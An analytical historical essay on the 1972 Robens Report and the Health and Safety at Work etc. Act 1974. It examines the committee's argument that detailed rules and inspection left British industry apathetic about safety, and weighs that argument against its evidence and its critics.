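# The Robens Report's argument that reliance on rules and inspectors leaves industry apathetic about safety

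## British workplace safety law before 1972 and the inquiry into it

The Robens Report, formally *Safety and Health at Work*, was published in July 1972 by a British committee of inquiry under Lord Robens. The committee concluded that the most important single reason for accidents at work was apathy, meaning a lack of interest in safety among directors, managers and workers. It blamed the law for much of this apathy. It thought that a mass of detailed rules, policed by inspectors, had led people in industry to treat safety as the state's responsibility, and that more rules and inspectors would not change that attitude. Parliament incorporated the argument into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which is still in force. In *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, the Australian lawyer Payne (2018) sent the whole report to a committee of the Queensland parliament as a precedent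 for dealing with employers who underpay their staff.

The law that Robens and his colleagues attacked had grown up over 170 years, and nobody had designed it.

### Statute by statute

Parliament began regulating working conditions in 1802 with an Act covering pauper apprentices in textile mills. That Act had no effective means of enforcement. The Factory Act of 1833 provided for four inspectors, who could enter any mill, make rules and use much the same powers as a magistrate. In 1844 Parliament added the first requirement to fence machinery, because women's clothing caught in it. It extended the law to other trades piecemeal, adding potteries and match works in 1864, foundries in 1867 and explosives factories in 1875. From 1891 ministers could issue special regulations for a single process without going back to Parliament, and they issued a great many. Farm workers had almost no protection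 before 1952, and most people in shops had no rules on their physical working conditions until 1963.

New safety laws were often responses to disasters. A mill fire that killed eight people at Keighley in Yorkshire shaped the fire provisions of the Factories Act 1959. The economist Sidney Webb had described this method in 1910: "Each successive statute aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil." The committee quoted him and thought the method had once been a strength. But adding a provision for each new problem meant that the law kept growing.

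The Robens committee counted nine groups of statutes in force by 1970, covering factories, commercial premises, mines and quarries, agriculture, explosives, petroleum, nuclear installations, radioactive substances, and fumes from chemical and similar works. Ministers had used their powers under these Acts to make nearly 500 statutory instruments, which are detailed regulations, including 247 under the Factories Act alone. In England, five government departments and seven central inspectorates shared enforcement, and over 1,600 local authorities across the country also took part. Some of the regulations still in force were decades old, including rules from 1902 for making felt hats and from 1903 for cutting files by hand. A set from 1921 covered a lead-making process that no longer existed.

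This large body of law left out many workers because each Act applied only to a particular type of premises. The Department of Employment estimated that about 5 million people were not covered, including those in schools, hospitals, airports and road haulage depots. The historian Sirrs (2015), in *Accidents and Apathy*, cites a 1977 official report that put the number at 8 million, almost a third of working people. A chemical works, by contrast, could fall under four Acts at once and be inspected by several bodies.

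The boundaries also caused delays. When contractors were due to demolish some empty oil tanks at Dudgeons Wharf, the local fire brigade decided that the site might be a factory and therefore the Factory Inspectorate's responsibility. The factory inspector who came could not tell whether the Factories Act or the construction regulations applied, so he asked his superior. Two weeks later, nobody had settled the question, and the site exploded. The committee complained that officials had spent the time on which law applied, when the urgent question was which expert knew most about the tanks. It was careful not to claim that the confusion caused the explosion.

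### Prescriptive rules, goal-setting duties and duty holders

Most of these provisions were prescriptive rules, which lay down what somebody must do or fit. Section 14 of the Factories Act 1961, for example, required the firm to fence securely every dangerous part of any machinery. Sirrs, in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, names temperature and ventilation as other typical subjects. Such rules are attractive because a manager knows what to install and an inspector can often see whether it is there.

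The fencing rule covered only the dangers that fell within its wording. From 1897 onwards the courts held that a fence had to keep the operator's body out of the machine but did not have to stop pieces of metal flying out of it. A firm whose machine threw fragments at its workers could therefore comply with the rule, though an injured worker might still sue it for negligence. Parliament left this reading in place for over 70 years, which the committee found scarcely credible. The rule also required the firm to keep the fence on only while the parts were "in motion or use", and the courts held that this phrase did not cover a machine that somebody was turning over slowly for a purpose other than its normal work.

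A goal-setting duty states the result and leaves the method to the person it binds. The United States adopted one in 1970, when President Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Alongside detailed standards, the Act placed on employers a general duty to provide employment free from recognised hazards. Such a duty covers fragments flying from a machine as well as its turning shaft. The employer can put up a screen, slow the machine down or change the process, as long as this removes the hazard. But everybody loses certainty, because an inspector can no longer settle the matter by looking for a fence and has to judge whether the employer has done enough.

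The duty holder is the person or firm with the legal duty, usually whoever creates or controls the risk. For a guard on a factory press, that was the occupier, meaning the company running the factory. Under the American general duty, it is the employer.

Real statutes mix the two kinds. Some of the old British provisions required only what was "reasonably practicable", and in 1962 the House of Lords, then the highest court, softened even the fencing rule by holding that a part counts as dangerous only if someone could reasonably foresee the danger. The law before 1974 therefore differed from the law after it in emphasis, though the difference was large.

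### What inspection amounted to

In an inspection-based system, officials visit workplaces, check them against the rules and act on breaches. Factory inspectors who found a breach could advise the firm, warn it or take it to court, but they seldom prosecuted. How often they visited depended heavily on the industry.

The Factory Inspectorate had over two-thirds of the central bodies' full-time staff. Of its 700 or so inspectors, about 450 were general inspectors, spread over 101 district offices and responsible for some 400,000 premises. They aimed to give each one a general inspection at least once every four years, or about once every thousand working days. That required 100,000 general visits a year, or about 222 for each inspector, roughly one every working day, in addition to visits to follow up defects, look into accidents and answer complaints. The figure is approximate, because the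 inspectorate set the four-year target for premises under the Factories Act and followed only "a somewhat similar approach" for the offices and shops in its charge. Counting only the 206,700 registered factories, docks, shipyards and warehouses, and leaving out building sites, whose number nobody knew, gives about 115 general visits a year for each inspector.

Other workplaces lived under a different regime altogether, as the staffing and visiting figures in the committee's report make clear.

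| Inspectorate | Inspectors | Sites | Usual interval between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories (general inspectors) | about 450 | about 400,000 | four years |
| Mines and quarries | 135 | 4,946 | as little as a week at some mines |
| Nuclear installations | 46 or about 70 | 29 | a month at most sites |
| Alkali and clean air (factory emissions) | 36 | 1,700 | six weeks to six months |
| Explosives | 9 | 170 factories and magazines | a year for factories, two for magazines |

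The committee gave two figures for the number of nuclear inspectors, about 70 in its text and 46 in an appendix, and both exceed the number of sites. Each mines inspector was responsible for about 37 mines and quarries, while a general factory inspector was responsible for nearly 900 premises. Farms with employees were also on the four-year inspection cycle. In England and Wales, some 420 Ministry of Agriculture field officers carried out these inspections. They also vetted grant applications and advised on pests, and spent little more than a quarter of their time on safety.

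The committee dismissed much more frequent visits as "manifestly impracticable", given the hundreds of thousands of workplaces. For factories, this objection has some force, since yearly visits at the same pace of work would have taken 1,800 general inspectors, four times as many as there were. But that is still far fewer than would be needed to station an inspector permanently in every works, which the Chief Inspector of Factories had ruled out as unthinkable in his annual report for 1969. In mining and nuclear power, the British state was already inspecting intensively, because the sites were few and an accident could be catastrophic. The committee's account mainly describes infrequent inspection. It acknowledged that its chapter on inspection drew mainly on the Factory Inspectorate and that some of its conclusions fitted the other bodies less well.

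### Why the government wanted an inquiry

The yearly death rate in factories fell from an average of 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But firms under the Factories Act reported more accidents of all kinds during the 1960s, rising from 192,517 in 1961 to 268,648 in 1964 and 322,390 in 1969.

It is hard to say how much of this increase was real. A Ministry of Labour survey in 1962 found that firms were reporting fewer than 60 per cent of the accidents they should have, so a modest improvement in reporting would have raised the count even if injuries had not increased. Sirrs lists better reporting among the causes of the jump in 1964, along with busier factories and the severe winter of 1962–63. Deaths at work showed no clear trend over the decade. Ministers and inspectors were still alarmed, and the committee later asked whether safety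 had reached a plateau.

The government first tried persuasion. From 1956 it urged firms to set up joint safety committees of managers and workers, but a 1964 survey found fewer of them in the largest firms than at the start. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour warned that it would seek powers to make the committees compulsory, and their number then rose from 5,826 to 9,847 in three years. The increase followed the threat, which counts against the view that state pressure weakens a firm's own effort.

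Meanwhile, an attempt to overhaul the statutes was making no progress. In December 1967 the ministry published proposals to merge and revise the Factories Act 1961 and the Offices, Shops and Railway Premises Act 1963. Over 300 organisations sent comments. During two years of meetings, officials came to doubt the project because the new Act would be the same kind of law as the old ones and would leave the tangle of other statutes in place. Unions and employers could not agree on how to proceed. Barbara Castle, the Labour minister who had inherited the proposals, introduced a narrower Bill on safety committees and an employment medical service, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the 1970 election. She had by then given up on tidying the existing law, and had told Parliament in March 1970 that "mere consolidation and revision of existing arrangements is not enough" (quoted in Ashton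 2022, *Why Robens?*).

Castle chose a committee largely to get past the deadlock, according to Sirrs. She wanted a small group to report quickly, in terms that both unions and employers could accept, and to look at the system as a whole without going into the detail of the statutes. She appointed Robens and six others on 29 May 1970. The vice-chairman, John Wood, was a law professor. Sydney Robinson came from the unions and George Beeby from industry. Anne Shaw was a management consultant, Sir Brian Windeyer was a radiology specialist, and Mervyn Pike was a Conservative MP.

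Their terms of reference were to review the provision for safety and health at work, except for transport workers while engaged in transport, and to consider whether to change either the main statutes or "the nature and extent of voluntary action". They were also to consider whether the public needed more protection from industrial hazards other than general pollution. Earlier official inquiries had dealt almost entirely with what the law should require and how to enforce it, in one industry or another. Because their terms included voluntary action, they could also ask how much to expect of the law. Ashton thinks the government already knew, in some detail, what answer it wanted.

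### Lord Robens and Aberfan

Alfred Robens had been a trade union official, a Labour MP from 1945 and, briefly in 1951, Minister of Labour. In Parliament he had campaigned to extend safety law to offices and shops. He left in 1960 to chair the National Coal Board, the state corporation that ran almost all of Britain's coal mines, and was still there when Castle was looking for someone to chair the inquiry. Victor Feather, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, suggested him.

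The choice of Robens to lead the inquiry was contentious because of Aberfan. In October 1966 a tip of colliery waste above that South Wales village collapsed and killed 144 people, most of them children. The tip belonged to the Coal Board, which Robens chaired. Ashton recounts that Robens was slow to go to the village and told an interviewer that unknown natural springs under the tip had caused the slide, although local people knew about the springs. The disaster tribunal severely criticised both the Board and Robens, notably for the time the Board took to admit liability. Professor Iain McLean, who went through the Aberfan papers after their release in 1997, called his appointment to the safety inquiry "beyond satire". Feather's support suggests, however, that Robens had kept his standing with the unions.

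Aberfan also fits poorly with a theory about too many rules. Parliament passed an Act on the safety of mine tips in 1969, three years after the tip at Aberfan collapsed. The committee fairly cited the case as an example of law made after the event, but the problem there was a gap in the rules rather than too many of them.

Robens already had a firm view on the main question when he came to the inquiry. In 1970, just as the committee was starting work, he published *Human Engineering*, a short book on the management of British industry. In it he complained that safety law made employers resentful and kept their attention on its minimum requirements. He wrote that inspectors and enforcement would become almost unnecessary once managements saw safety as part of running an efficient business.

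## The committee's evidence and its early critics

The committee argued that apathy caused more accidents at work than anything else, and that the mass of law and inspection kept people apathetic. Hardly anyone disputed that many firms neglected safety. Hansard (1973) records the Labour MP Neil Kinnock telling the House of Commons that anyone with a fortnight's experience of a steelworks could have told the committee so in ten minutes. But he rejected the second claim, for which the committee had the least evidence. He said that blaming the law for apathy was "like saying that the crutch has made the cripple".

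### Submissions, visits and impressions

The committee received written submissions from 183 organisations and individuals and heard some of them in person. Its members talked to inspectors, managers and trade unionists, visited workplaces in Britain, and travelled to Canada, the United States, Sweden and West Germany. They commissioned reviews of existing research. But they never measured apathy, so they could not say how common it was or whether it was worse where there were more rules. They wrote that "our deliberations over the course of two years" had left them in no doubt that apathy was the main cause of accidents.

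The Robens Report argued that the law made industry apathetic about safety. As evidence, it said the committee had often met people who thought of safety as a matter of rules imposed from outside, such as witnesses who wanted inspectors to visit workplaces more often. This evidence is weak because it treats disagreement with the committee's conclusion as a symptom of apathy, when a witness could want more inspections simply because inspections worked.

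The inspectors had something closer to direct evidence. Sirrs quotes T. W. McCullough, the Chief Inspector of Factories, who complained in his report for 1961 that many employers seemed to rely on his inspectors to deal with safety problems in their works. McCullough was in a good position to know, but his remark doesn't show whether those employers would have taken charge of safety themselves or done nothing if they had had no inspectors to rely on.

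The committee made a similar observation about safety officers, whom some firms employed to prevent accidents. The law already required a few of these appointments in shipbuilding and construction, and the committee thought the results had not been encouraging. It warned that a compulsory appointment could lead others in the firm to act as though they had less responsibility, but it named no firm where this had happened. The committee's argument about inspectors depends on people reacting to an inspector in the same way.

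The submissions also did not all carry equal weight. The committee's secretary, Matthew Wake, and his staff were civil servants on loan, and Wake came from the Department of Employment, which ran the Factory Inspectorate. Sirrs found in the archives that the department also wrote background papers to get the committee started. One of the committee's first speakers, in July 1970, was John Plumbe, by then Chief Inspector, who argued that enforcement was bringing diminishing returns. By November the secretariat was reporting that the inspectorate believed a mass of detailed law might inhibit "self-help" in industry. The committee made much the same point in its final text.

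C. R. Dale of the Trades Union Congress (TUC) gave the opposite view in August 1970. He wanted more inspectors, higher fines and specific rules, because he thought general requirements were harder to enforce. Sirrs concludes that the committee quickly dismissed this view but accepted the inspectorate's without critical scrutiny. By January 1971, before its foreign visits began in March, the committee had already agreed that legislation alone could achieve only so much.

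The inspectorate knew more about factories than any other witness, but it had long preferred persuasion to prosecution and was defending that practice. Because the inspectorate had chosen not to try stricter enforcement, the committee needed some outside evidence to judge whether it would work.

The committee reported a "strong impression" that routine inspection visits were "brief, superficial and usually unproductive". It may well have been right, given how many premises each inspector had to cover. This gives reason to doubt that such visits did much good, but it does not show that they did harm. An employer might still have relied on the idea of an inspector who seldom came, and the committee's argument was partly about such beliefs. The impression is equally consistent with the view that inspectors needed more time. The committee wanted them to experiment with team visits and in-depth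 safety audits.

### Accidents that broke no rule

The committee's best figures came from construction. In 1966 a team of factory inspectors monitored 140 building sites for six months. Of the 270 reportable accidents on those sites, only 50, or 19 per cent, appeared to result from clear breaches of the regulations. The committee said extra regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents had to do with habits of work, untidy sites and human error.

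The committee's estimate for factories was rougher. About four-fifths of reported accidents were "common accidents", such as falls, injuries from handling materials and blows from falling objects. The committee had heard that perhaps one in six of these involved a breach of a specific regulation, which would be about 13 per cent of all reported accidents. Even if every accident outside the "common" group had involved a breach, only about a third of all reported accidents would have involved one.

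So even perfect obedience to the existing rules would not have prevented most accidents. This seriously weakens the view that inspectors only needed to enforce the existing law, but it doesn't show whether the rules made anyone careless. A builder may leave loose timber lying about because he thinks safety is the inspector's job, or because nobody pays for the time it takes to clear it away.

The survey may also understate what enforcement could do. Inspectors watched these sites for six months, which may have made the builders obey the regulations more carefully than usual. A count of reportable accidents also gives a sprained back the same weight as a lost hand.

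Less law may also be the wrong response to such figures. Peter Jacques of the TUC argued, in a remark that Kinnock read to the Commons, that the fact that bad law is ineffective "does not mean there is no place for good law". A general duty to keep a site safe, for example, would cover loose timber. The committee wanted duties of this kind, so it disagreed with the unions about the content of the law less than it appeared to.

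### Death rates, good firms and power presses

The longest series of figures did little to support the committee's argument. The death rate in factories had fallen by about three-quarters since the first decade of the century, while ministers and Parliament kept adding rules. The committee attributed the fall to rising expectations, improved technology and better medical care, which kept more injured people alive. It also had "little doubt" that the traditional approach had served Britain well, though it thought this was hard to prove.

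The committee worried that this improvement had stopped, and suggested that the old methods might be yielding diminishing returns, or that larger and more complex industry might be creating new hazards as fast as people removed the old ones. Either could explain a plateau without anyone being apathetic. The Chief Inspector's report for 1969, which the committee quoted in support, credited better guarding with preventing a very large number of accidents. If the easy gains had run out because firms had already fitted the guards, the plateau was partly a result of prescriptive rules having worked.

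The accident totals were no more reliable. When officials repeated the 1962 survey of under-reporting in 1964, firms were still failing to report 40 per cent of the accidents they should have, according to Sirrs, and the figure was 50 per cent in factories with fewer than 100 workers. The committee accepted that the statistics were imperfect and relied instead on what it called direct observation.

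The Robens Report also attributed apathy to the rarity of serious accidents in any one person's experience, which has nothing to do with the law. At the average death rate of the 1960s, a factory with 100 workers would have had one death in about 220 years. Most managers of such a factory would retire without ever seeing one, so they might understandably give their attention to other things, and repealing regulations would not change this.

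The committee also visited a firm whose accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's. The directors had issued a written safety policy, new workers earned a bonus for passing a safety test, every department held a monthly safety meeting, and nobody could use new equipment without a clearance certificate. The committee named Esso's refinery at Fawley and British Leyland's car plant at Longbridge as places where accidents had fallen sharply after management introduced a planned safety programme.

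These cases suggest that management matters a great deal, although they are a handful of successes that the committee picked out. They fit poorly with the claim that reliance on law makes industry apathetic, because the firms achieved their results under the old system of regulations and inspectors. That system had not made these firms indifferent, whatever it did to other employers.

Britain in 1970 offered some ways to test the claim. Schools, hospitals and similar workplaces lay largely outside the safety statutes, so if the mass of law was making employers passive, these workplaces should have been more alert to danger than factories were. Mines were inspected frequently, so by the same argument their managers should have made especially little effort. Sirrs, however, describes the nationalised coal industry as having a relatively well-developed approach to safety. This comparison is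 heavily confounded, because the dangers of mining lead to both more inspection and more attention from managers. The committee did not use either comparison to test its claim, and it recommended bringing the uncovered workers within the new law.

The committee itself published the strongest figures against its general preference for fewer rules. Accidents at power presses, which stamp or shape metal, were usually serious, and workers often lost a hand or fingers. Ministers made the Power Presses Regulations in 1965. Reported accidents at the machines covered by the regulations fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, a drop of 68 per cent. The committee thought that nobody could prove a direct causal link, but called the figures "strong prima facie evidence" that regulations can work in certain circumstances.

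The caution is reasonable, because the totals do not show how many presses were in use or whether 1964 was an unusually bad year. But reported accidents of all kinds under the Factories Act rose by a fifth between 1964 and 1969, so the improvement in power presses went against the general trend. The committee was also impressed by foreign experience of rules requiring safety cabs on tractors, although Britain's own rules had come into force only in 1970.

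The committee reconciled these cases with its argument by saying that a regulation suits a problem that officials can describe precisely and that is unlikely to change, which is true of a press but not of an untidy building site. That is a sensible way to choose between a regulation and a voluntary code. But it does not answer the objection to the committee's claim that the mass of law makes people apathetic, because the press regulations added to that mass and accidents still fell. The committee could reply that each rule may do good on its own while the whole mass does harm, but it had only impressions, rather than evidence, of the effect of the whole mass.

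### Prosecutions and fines

The committee's critics drew their strongest evidence from its own figures on enforcement. Factory inspectors made about 300,000 visits in 1970 and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences. Yet they told the committee that nearly every visit revealed several breaches they could have prosecuted. They were therefore prosecuting well under 1% of the breaches they found, and the committee considered the Factory Inspectorate the most active of all the inspectorates in bringing prosecutions.

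The penalties were also small. The maximum fine was £300 for certain offences under the Factories Act and £50 under the farm safety Acts, and magistrates rarely went that high. In 1970 the average fine for safety and health offences under the Factories Act was £40, which the committee thought would trouble hardly any firm. Fewer than 3,000 fines of £40 over 300,000 visits come to less than 40p a visit. An employer who considered only the fine therefore had almost no financial reason to obey, though a conviction could also bring bad publicity in the local press, which inspectors valued.

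Kinnock told the Commons that in the following year there were 268,000 reported accidents and 1,330 prosecutions, or one prosecution for every 200 accidents. His figures confirm that court action was rare, but they do not show that enforcement had halved, because he counted prosecutions and the committee had counted offences.

Inspectors could also ask a court to stop a dangerous process or order an improvement. In 1970 they made 12 such applications under the two main sections of the Factories Act. The committee described a London asbestos firm that inspectors had visited many times between 1953 and its closure in 1968. The inspectors knew that conditions there were unsatisfactory and successfully prosecuted the firm in 1964, but as far as the committee could tell, they never sought a court order to improve the conditions. In 1970 several former employees won substantial damages for asbestosis,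 a lung disease.

The committee had argued that a system of rules and inspectors could not go on raising standards, but these facts suggested that Britain had never seriously enforced its rules. R. W. Rideout, who wrote a research paper for the committee, judged that the Factory Inspectorate had gone beyond moderate enforcement to what was "not enforcement at all". Kinnock quoted him and concluded that Britain already had self-regulation, which was the committee's remedy and meant that firms and their workers would control their own risks within a framework of law. He said the safety net was so loose that "the offending fish almost have to volunteer to be caught". On this view, self-regulation had caused the apathy that the committee found, and the cure was to enforce the law.

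The committee's explanation and Kinnock's both predict indifferent employers under a large body of law, which is what everybody could see. Choosing between them would have required comparing places or periods with strict enforcement to those without it. Plumbe had warned in his report for 1969 that standards would suffer "if a situation ever arose" in which his inspectors tried rigid enforcement and industry stopped asking them for advice, which implies that this had not yet happened.

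The committee said that rigorous enforcement was impossible because there were too many workplaces and too many regulations. It also said that criminal courts deal with what has already happened, when the real need is to correct the underlying weakness. Finally, it said that few breaches came from reckless indifference to injury, and that most came from carelessness, oversight, ignorance, lack of means, poor supervision or inefficiency, for which punishment was unsuitable.

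The first answer is about cost. Kinnock said the inspectorates had just over 1,000 inspectors in total for 1.25 million establishments, and he wanted 5,000 or 6,000. The committee could reasonably call that expensive, but the expense doesn't show that a larger force would have made firms more apathetic. The second answer is a stronger argument against prosecution than against inspection in general, since an inspector can order a repair before anyone is hurt. The committee accepted this when it proposed new powers for inspectors to issue such orders themselves. The third answer is hard to reconcile with the committee's own diagnosis, because if apathy was the main cause of accidents, one would expect more offences to arise from indifference.

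The committee still wanted prosecutions for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury, and much higher maximum fines. Payne drew on these passages when he urged Queensland to make criminal proceedings available for extreme cases of wage theft. He told the state's parliamentary committee that Robens had rejected monitoring as the solution but had kept an underlying deterrent. This is a fair reading, and it strengthens the objection, because by asking for heavier penalties the committee admitted that the old ones had been too weak to test what deterrence could do.

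The committee also cited two field studies of how factory inspectors enforced the law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had discussed one of them in a 1970 working paper. W. G. Carson of London University had published the other, *White Collar Crime and the Enforcement of Factory Legislation*, in the *British Journal of Criminology* that year. The committee valued the studies for their description of inspectors who relied mainly on advice and kept the threat of prosecution in the background. But such descriptions cannot establish that persuasion prevents more accidents than prosecution.

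Carson's title classed breaches of factory law as crimes. Sirrs cites a later paper, from 1979, in which Carson argued that giving enforcement to a separate inspectorate rather than the police made factory offences look like lesser crimes. If so, the old system could have encouraged apathy in a different way from the one the committee described. Employers would have learned from lenient inspectors that safety law was not very serious, and the remedy would have been more enforcement.

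The critics had no British example of strict enforcement, so they could not show that it would have worked either. They could point to the power presses and to the safety committees that firms set up after the government threatened compulsion. Both suggest that firms responded to pressure, but neither shows what an inspectorate five times the size would have achieved.

### Other explanations for neglect

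Kinnock thought that employers neglected safety because precautions slowed down work, equipment cost money and supervision took effort, while insurance covered the damages if somebody was hurt. He added that workers, too, had come to think in terms of compensation, and remembered a colleague explaining that compensation for the loss of a little finger had paid for a family holiday in Italy. Repealing regulations would not change any of these incentives.

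Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong made a similar argument in *Safety or Profit* (1973), but started from the pressure on workers to keep production going. They argued that it is easy to blame an accident on inattention, poor supervision or the worker's own fault, and that doing so ends the inquiry too early. If a man is hurt reaching into a running machine to clear a blockage, an investigator may record carelessness. But if stopping the machine would have held up the line and brought a foreman over, the man may have understood the danger and taken the risk because his job seemed to require it.

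This challenges the committee's first claim as well as its second. Indifference and production pressure can lead to the same accident, and an accident form will not show which was the cause. But they need different remedies. Training and propaganda may help a worker who has not thought about the danger, but will do little for one who is under pressure to keep working. The committee had noticed this pressure, and warned that good intentions in the boardroom were useless if managers nearer the shop floor remained "preoccupied exclusively with production problems". But it attributed the problem to attitudes and organisation, while Nichols and Armstrong attributed it to the drive for profit.

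In *The Hazards of Work* (1973), Patrick Kinnersly attacked the assumption of shared interests that made self-regulation look safe. The committee had written that employers and workers had a "greater natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters, and that there was no legitimate scope for bargaining over it. Kinnersly called this "a dangerous myth" and linked it to what he saw as the fiction that carelessness causes most accidents, so everyone need only cooperate to prevent them.

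He had a point about costs. Both sides would prefer fewer injuries if prevention were free, but the employer has to pay for the guards that protect workers from injury. The committee estimated that accidents cost the nation about £200 million a year and urged firms to work out their own share. A firm that did so might find that safety saved it money. But if it found that insurers, the state and injured workers bore most of the cost, the calculation would give it no reason to change.

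Sirrs places these writers, together with Anthony Woolf's 1973 article *Robens Report—The Wrong Approach*, in a line of criticism that historians have continued. Arthur McIvor, for example, has described the emphasis on apathy as a way of blaming the victim. The text of the report does not support this. In its chapter on management, the committee wrote that if indifference and apathy were the greatest obstacles to safety, "employers must first look to their own attitudes". It expected everyone else in a firm to follow the directors' example. Sirrs reads the report as holding managers at least as responsible as workers, and probably more so.

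That answers the charge of blaming workers, but it is a weaker reply to Nichols and Armstrong, since directors may put output first because of competition rather than a lack of interest in safety. It does not answer Kinnock, because he blamed managers too and wanted the law to make their neglect expensive.

Other critics questioned what voluntary codes, which the committee preferred to regulations, could achieve. Mainwaring, a former deputy chief inspector of factories, said publicly, in a remark Kinnock repeated, that the committee was putting "too much faith in human nature" unless inspectors could back the codes with legal orders and, where necessary, the criminal courts. The solicitor W. H. Thompson called self-regulation a euphemism for no regulation at all. R. C. Simpson pointed out in the *Modern Law Review* that an injured worker could sue an employer for breaking a statutory regulation,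 so replacing regulations with codes would narrow that right.

Robert Baldwin returned to the subject in *Rules and Government* (1995), arguing that the committee's wish for cooperation between employers and workers had given it a distorted view of rules and enforcement, "almost a starry-eyed one". The committee had anticipated such criticism. It denied that it was "advocating a slacker approach" and said that firms which solved more of their own problems would free inspectors to concentrate on serious ones. That depended on the number of inspectors and how they used the time this freed, and the committee could not guarantee either.

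### Why the diagnosis was persuasive

Many people accepted the committee's conclusion, even if the evidence for it was this thin. Sirrs argues that the conclusion was highly convincing in the circumstances of the time. He sets aside whether it was correct, so his account explains the committee's success but adds no evidence for its conclusion.

Part of the explanation is that inspectors had relied on persuasion for over a century. Sirrs cites the historian Peter Bartrip, who found that factory inspectors became less ready to prosecute during the nineteenth century. They had few resources and were reluctant to take middle-class businessmen to court, since many of these men were magistrates themselves. By 1970 persuasion was the inspectorate's settled method, and the committee's conclusion made it a principle.

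Safety specialists were also increasingly looking for the causes of accidents in training, supervision and the way a firm organised its work, while the Factories Act 1961 dealt mainly with physical conditions. In 1962 almost two-thirds of reported factory accidents were everyday falls, knocks and handling injuries, and inspectors thought legislation could not prevent most of these. A committee that listened to the inspectors would naturally conclude that the next improvement had to come from management.

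Economic worries also gave politicians who wanted more efficient firms a reason to treat safety as a branch of good management. Britain's share of world trade fell from about 20 per cent in 1955 to 13 per cent in 1970. Output per worker in 1965 was 32 per cent higher in West Germany than in Britain, and 84 per cent higher in the United States. In 1967 officials estimated that Britain was losing 23 million working days a year to accidents and disease at work, ten times as many as to strikes. Robens had already treated safety as part of good management in *Human Engineering*.

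He had also sat on the Donovan Commission, a royal commission that reported on trade unions and employers in 1968. It found that informal dealings on the shop floor were undermining the official system of national agreements, and proposed using the law to strengthen voluntary arrangements in the workplace. Sirrs sees a parallel with the safety committee's later proposals. Both main parties had been reluctant to interfere in relations between employers and unions, so they could accept a plan for legal support of voluntary effort more easily than a much larger inspectorate.

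The plan also offered what both sides wanted, since the unions would get a law that covered almost every worker and employers would get fewer detailed regulations. When Kinnock attacked the diagnosis in May 1973, the junior employment minister Dudley Smith answered by reading out the committee's paragraph on apathy and promised stiffer penalties for offenders. According to Hansard, he also announced legislation to carry out the main recommendations. Three months earlier, the TUC and the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' organisation, had written jointly to the Employment Secretary to ask for this legislation.

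## From the report to the general duties of the 1974 Act

The fifth chapter of the Robens Report had already set out the legislation that the TUC and the CBI asked for in 1973. It proposed a single enabling Act, with little technical detail, that would state the basic duties of employers and workers and give ministers the power to make regulations. Wherever practicable, the regulations would state only the objective, and codes of practice written by industry, standards bodies or a new national safety authority would describe ways of achieving it. As a general rule, ministers would make a regulation only if a code had proved inadequate.

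The statement of duties was the committee's most direct answer to apathy. Under the old law a manager could look up the regulation for a machine, comply with it and think no further. A general duty would bind him even where no regulation existed. It would also let inspectors act on any danger they saw, whereas before they had no authority to go beyond the regulations. Some lawyers told the committee that the statement would only repeat the common law, under which an employer already owed his workers reasonable care. The committee replied that few laymen knew the common law. That is probably true, but the proposal still depended on managers paying more attention to a broad duty than they had paid to precise rules.

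The committee proposed codes of practice to deal with the problem of obsolete rules. Officials had recently taken five years on average to turn a first draft into a regulation, and fifteen in one case. The committee had two existing schemes in mind as models. The Alkali Act required chemical works to use the "best practicable means" to prevent harmful emissions, and the chief inspector, after discussions with industry, published standards that met this test. The Asbestos Regulations 1969 required firms to protect workers from dangerous dust, and the Factory Inspectorate gave the numbers in a note. The committee accepted that Parliament would lose some control over the detail.

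Lord Avebury, a Liberal, opened the House of Lords debate on the plan in January 1973 and supported it. He cited the Chief Inspector's figure of 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, and said that no conceivable increase in their number would let them police industry thoroughly from outside. Lord Drumalbyn replied for the government that the organisations it had consulted largely favoured the broad approach. But Avebury reported that many unions thought the proposed enforcement powers too weak.

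One of Avebury's own examples, recorded in Hansard, raised a difficulty for the preference for codes. An official advisory committee had published a code on noise in 1971, yet some 600,000 workers still faced noise that could damage their hearing. The code was then at most two years old, but Professor Richards of Loughborough University expected the situation to get worse despite it. The Robens committee had made an exception for noise because it thought cost and competition would stop firms from following a code quickly enough. But cost and competition also affect spending on ventilation or guards, so it is hard to see why the exception should apply only to noise.

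The Conservatives lost office in March 1974 before they could legislate, and the new Labour government passed the Act that July.

### Duties on whoever creates the risk

The committee wanted to place each duty on an identifiable person who could reasonably be held responsible, and the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 starts with the employer. Under section 2, every employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of his employees at work. This includes providing safe machinery and systems of work, training and supervision, and safe ways of handling substances. Because the duty applies to employers whatever their type of premises, it covered most of the millions of workers whom the earlier statutes had missed.

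Section 3 extends the employer's duty to anyone else his business may affect, such as passers-by and contractors. Section 4 places duties on people who control premises where others work or use machinery provided for them. The committee had come across a laundry owner who, when a factory inspector warned him about a defective spin-dryer, moved it to a self-service launderette that he also ran. Nobody worked there, so the safety statutes did not apply, and the machine seriously injured two children. Under the new Act, he would have owed a duty to his customers.

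Section 6 applies before equipment reaches the workplace, to those who design, make, import or supply it for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when properly used. They must also carry out the necessary tests and make information about safe use available. Makers of substances have similar duties. A supplier need not repeat someone else's tests if it is reasonable to rely on the results.

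Section 7 also requires workers to take reasonable care of themselves and others and to cooperate with their employer on safety. Kevin Myers (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, points out that people often misread this as making workers and managers equally responsible, when the main duty remains with the employer. Myers and three colleagues, all former staff of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), checked each of the committee's recommendations against what happened.

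The committee had proposed one authority, with people from industry and the unions on its managing board. Parliament instead created two bodies, a Health and Safety Commission to represent those interests and a Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to employ the inspectors. According to Myers, the split was partly meant to protect the inspectors' decisions from the interests on the Commission. The two bodies merged in 2009.

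Two further recommendations were meant to make managers think about safety. Section 2 requires employers to write a safety policy and show it to their staff, as the committee had wanted. The new bodies at first refused to give firms a template, because they thought the value came from working out the policy and feared that firms would copy a template just to satisfy the law. They later gave way and produced guidance, mainly for smaller firms.

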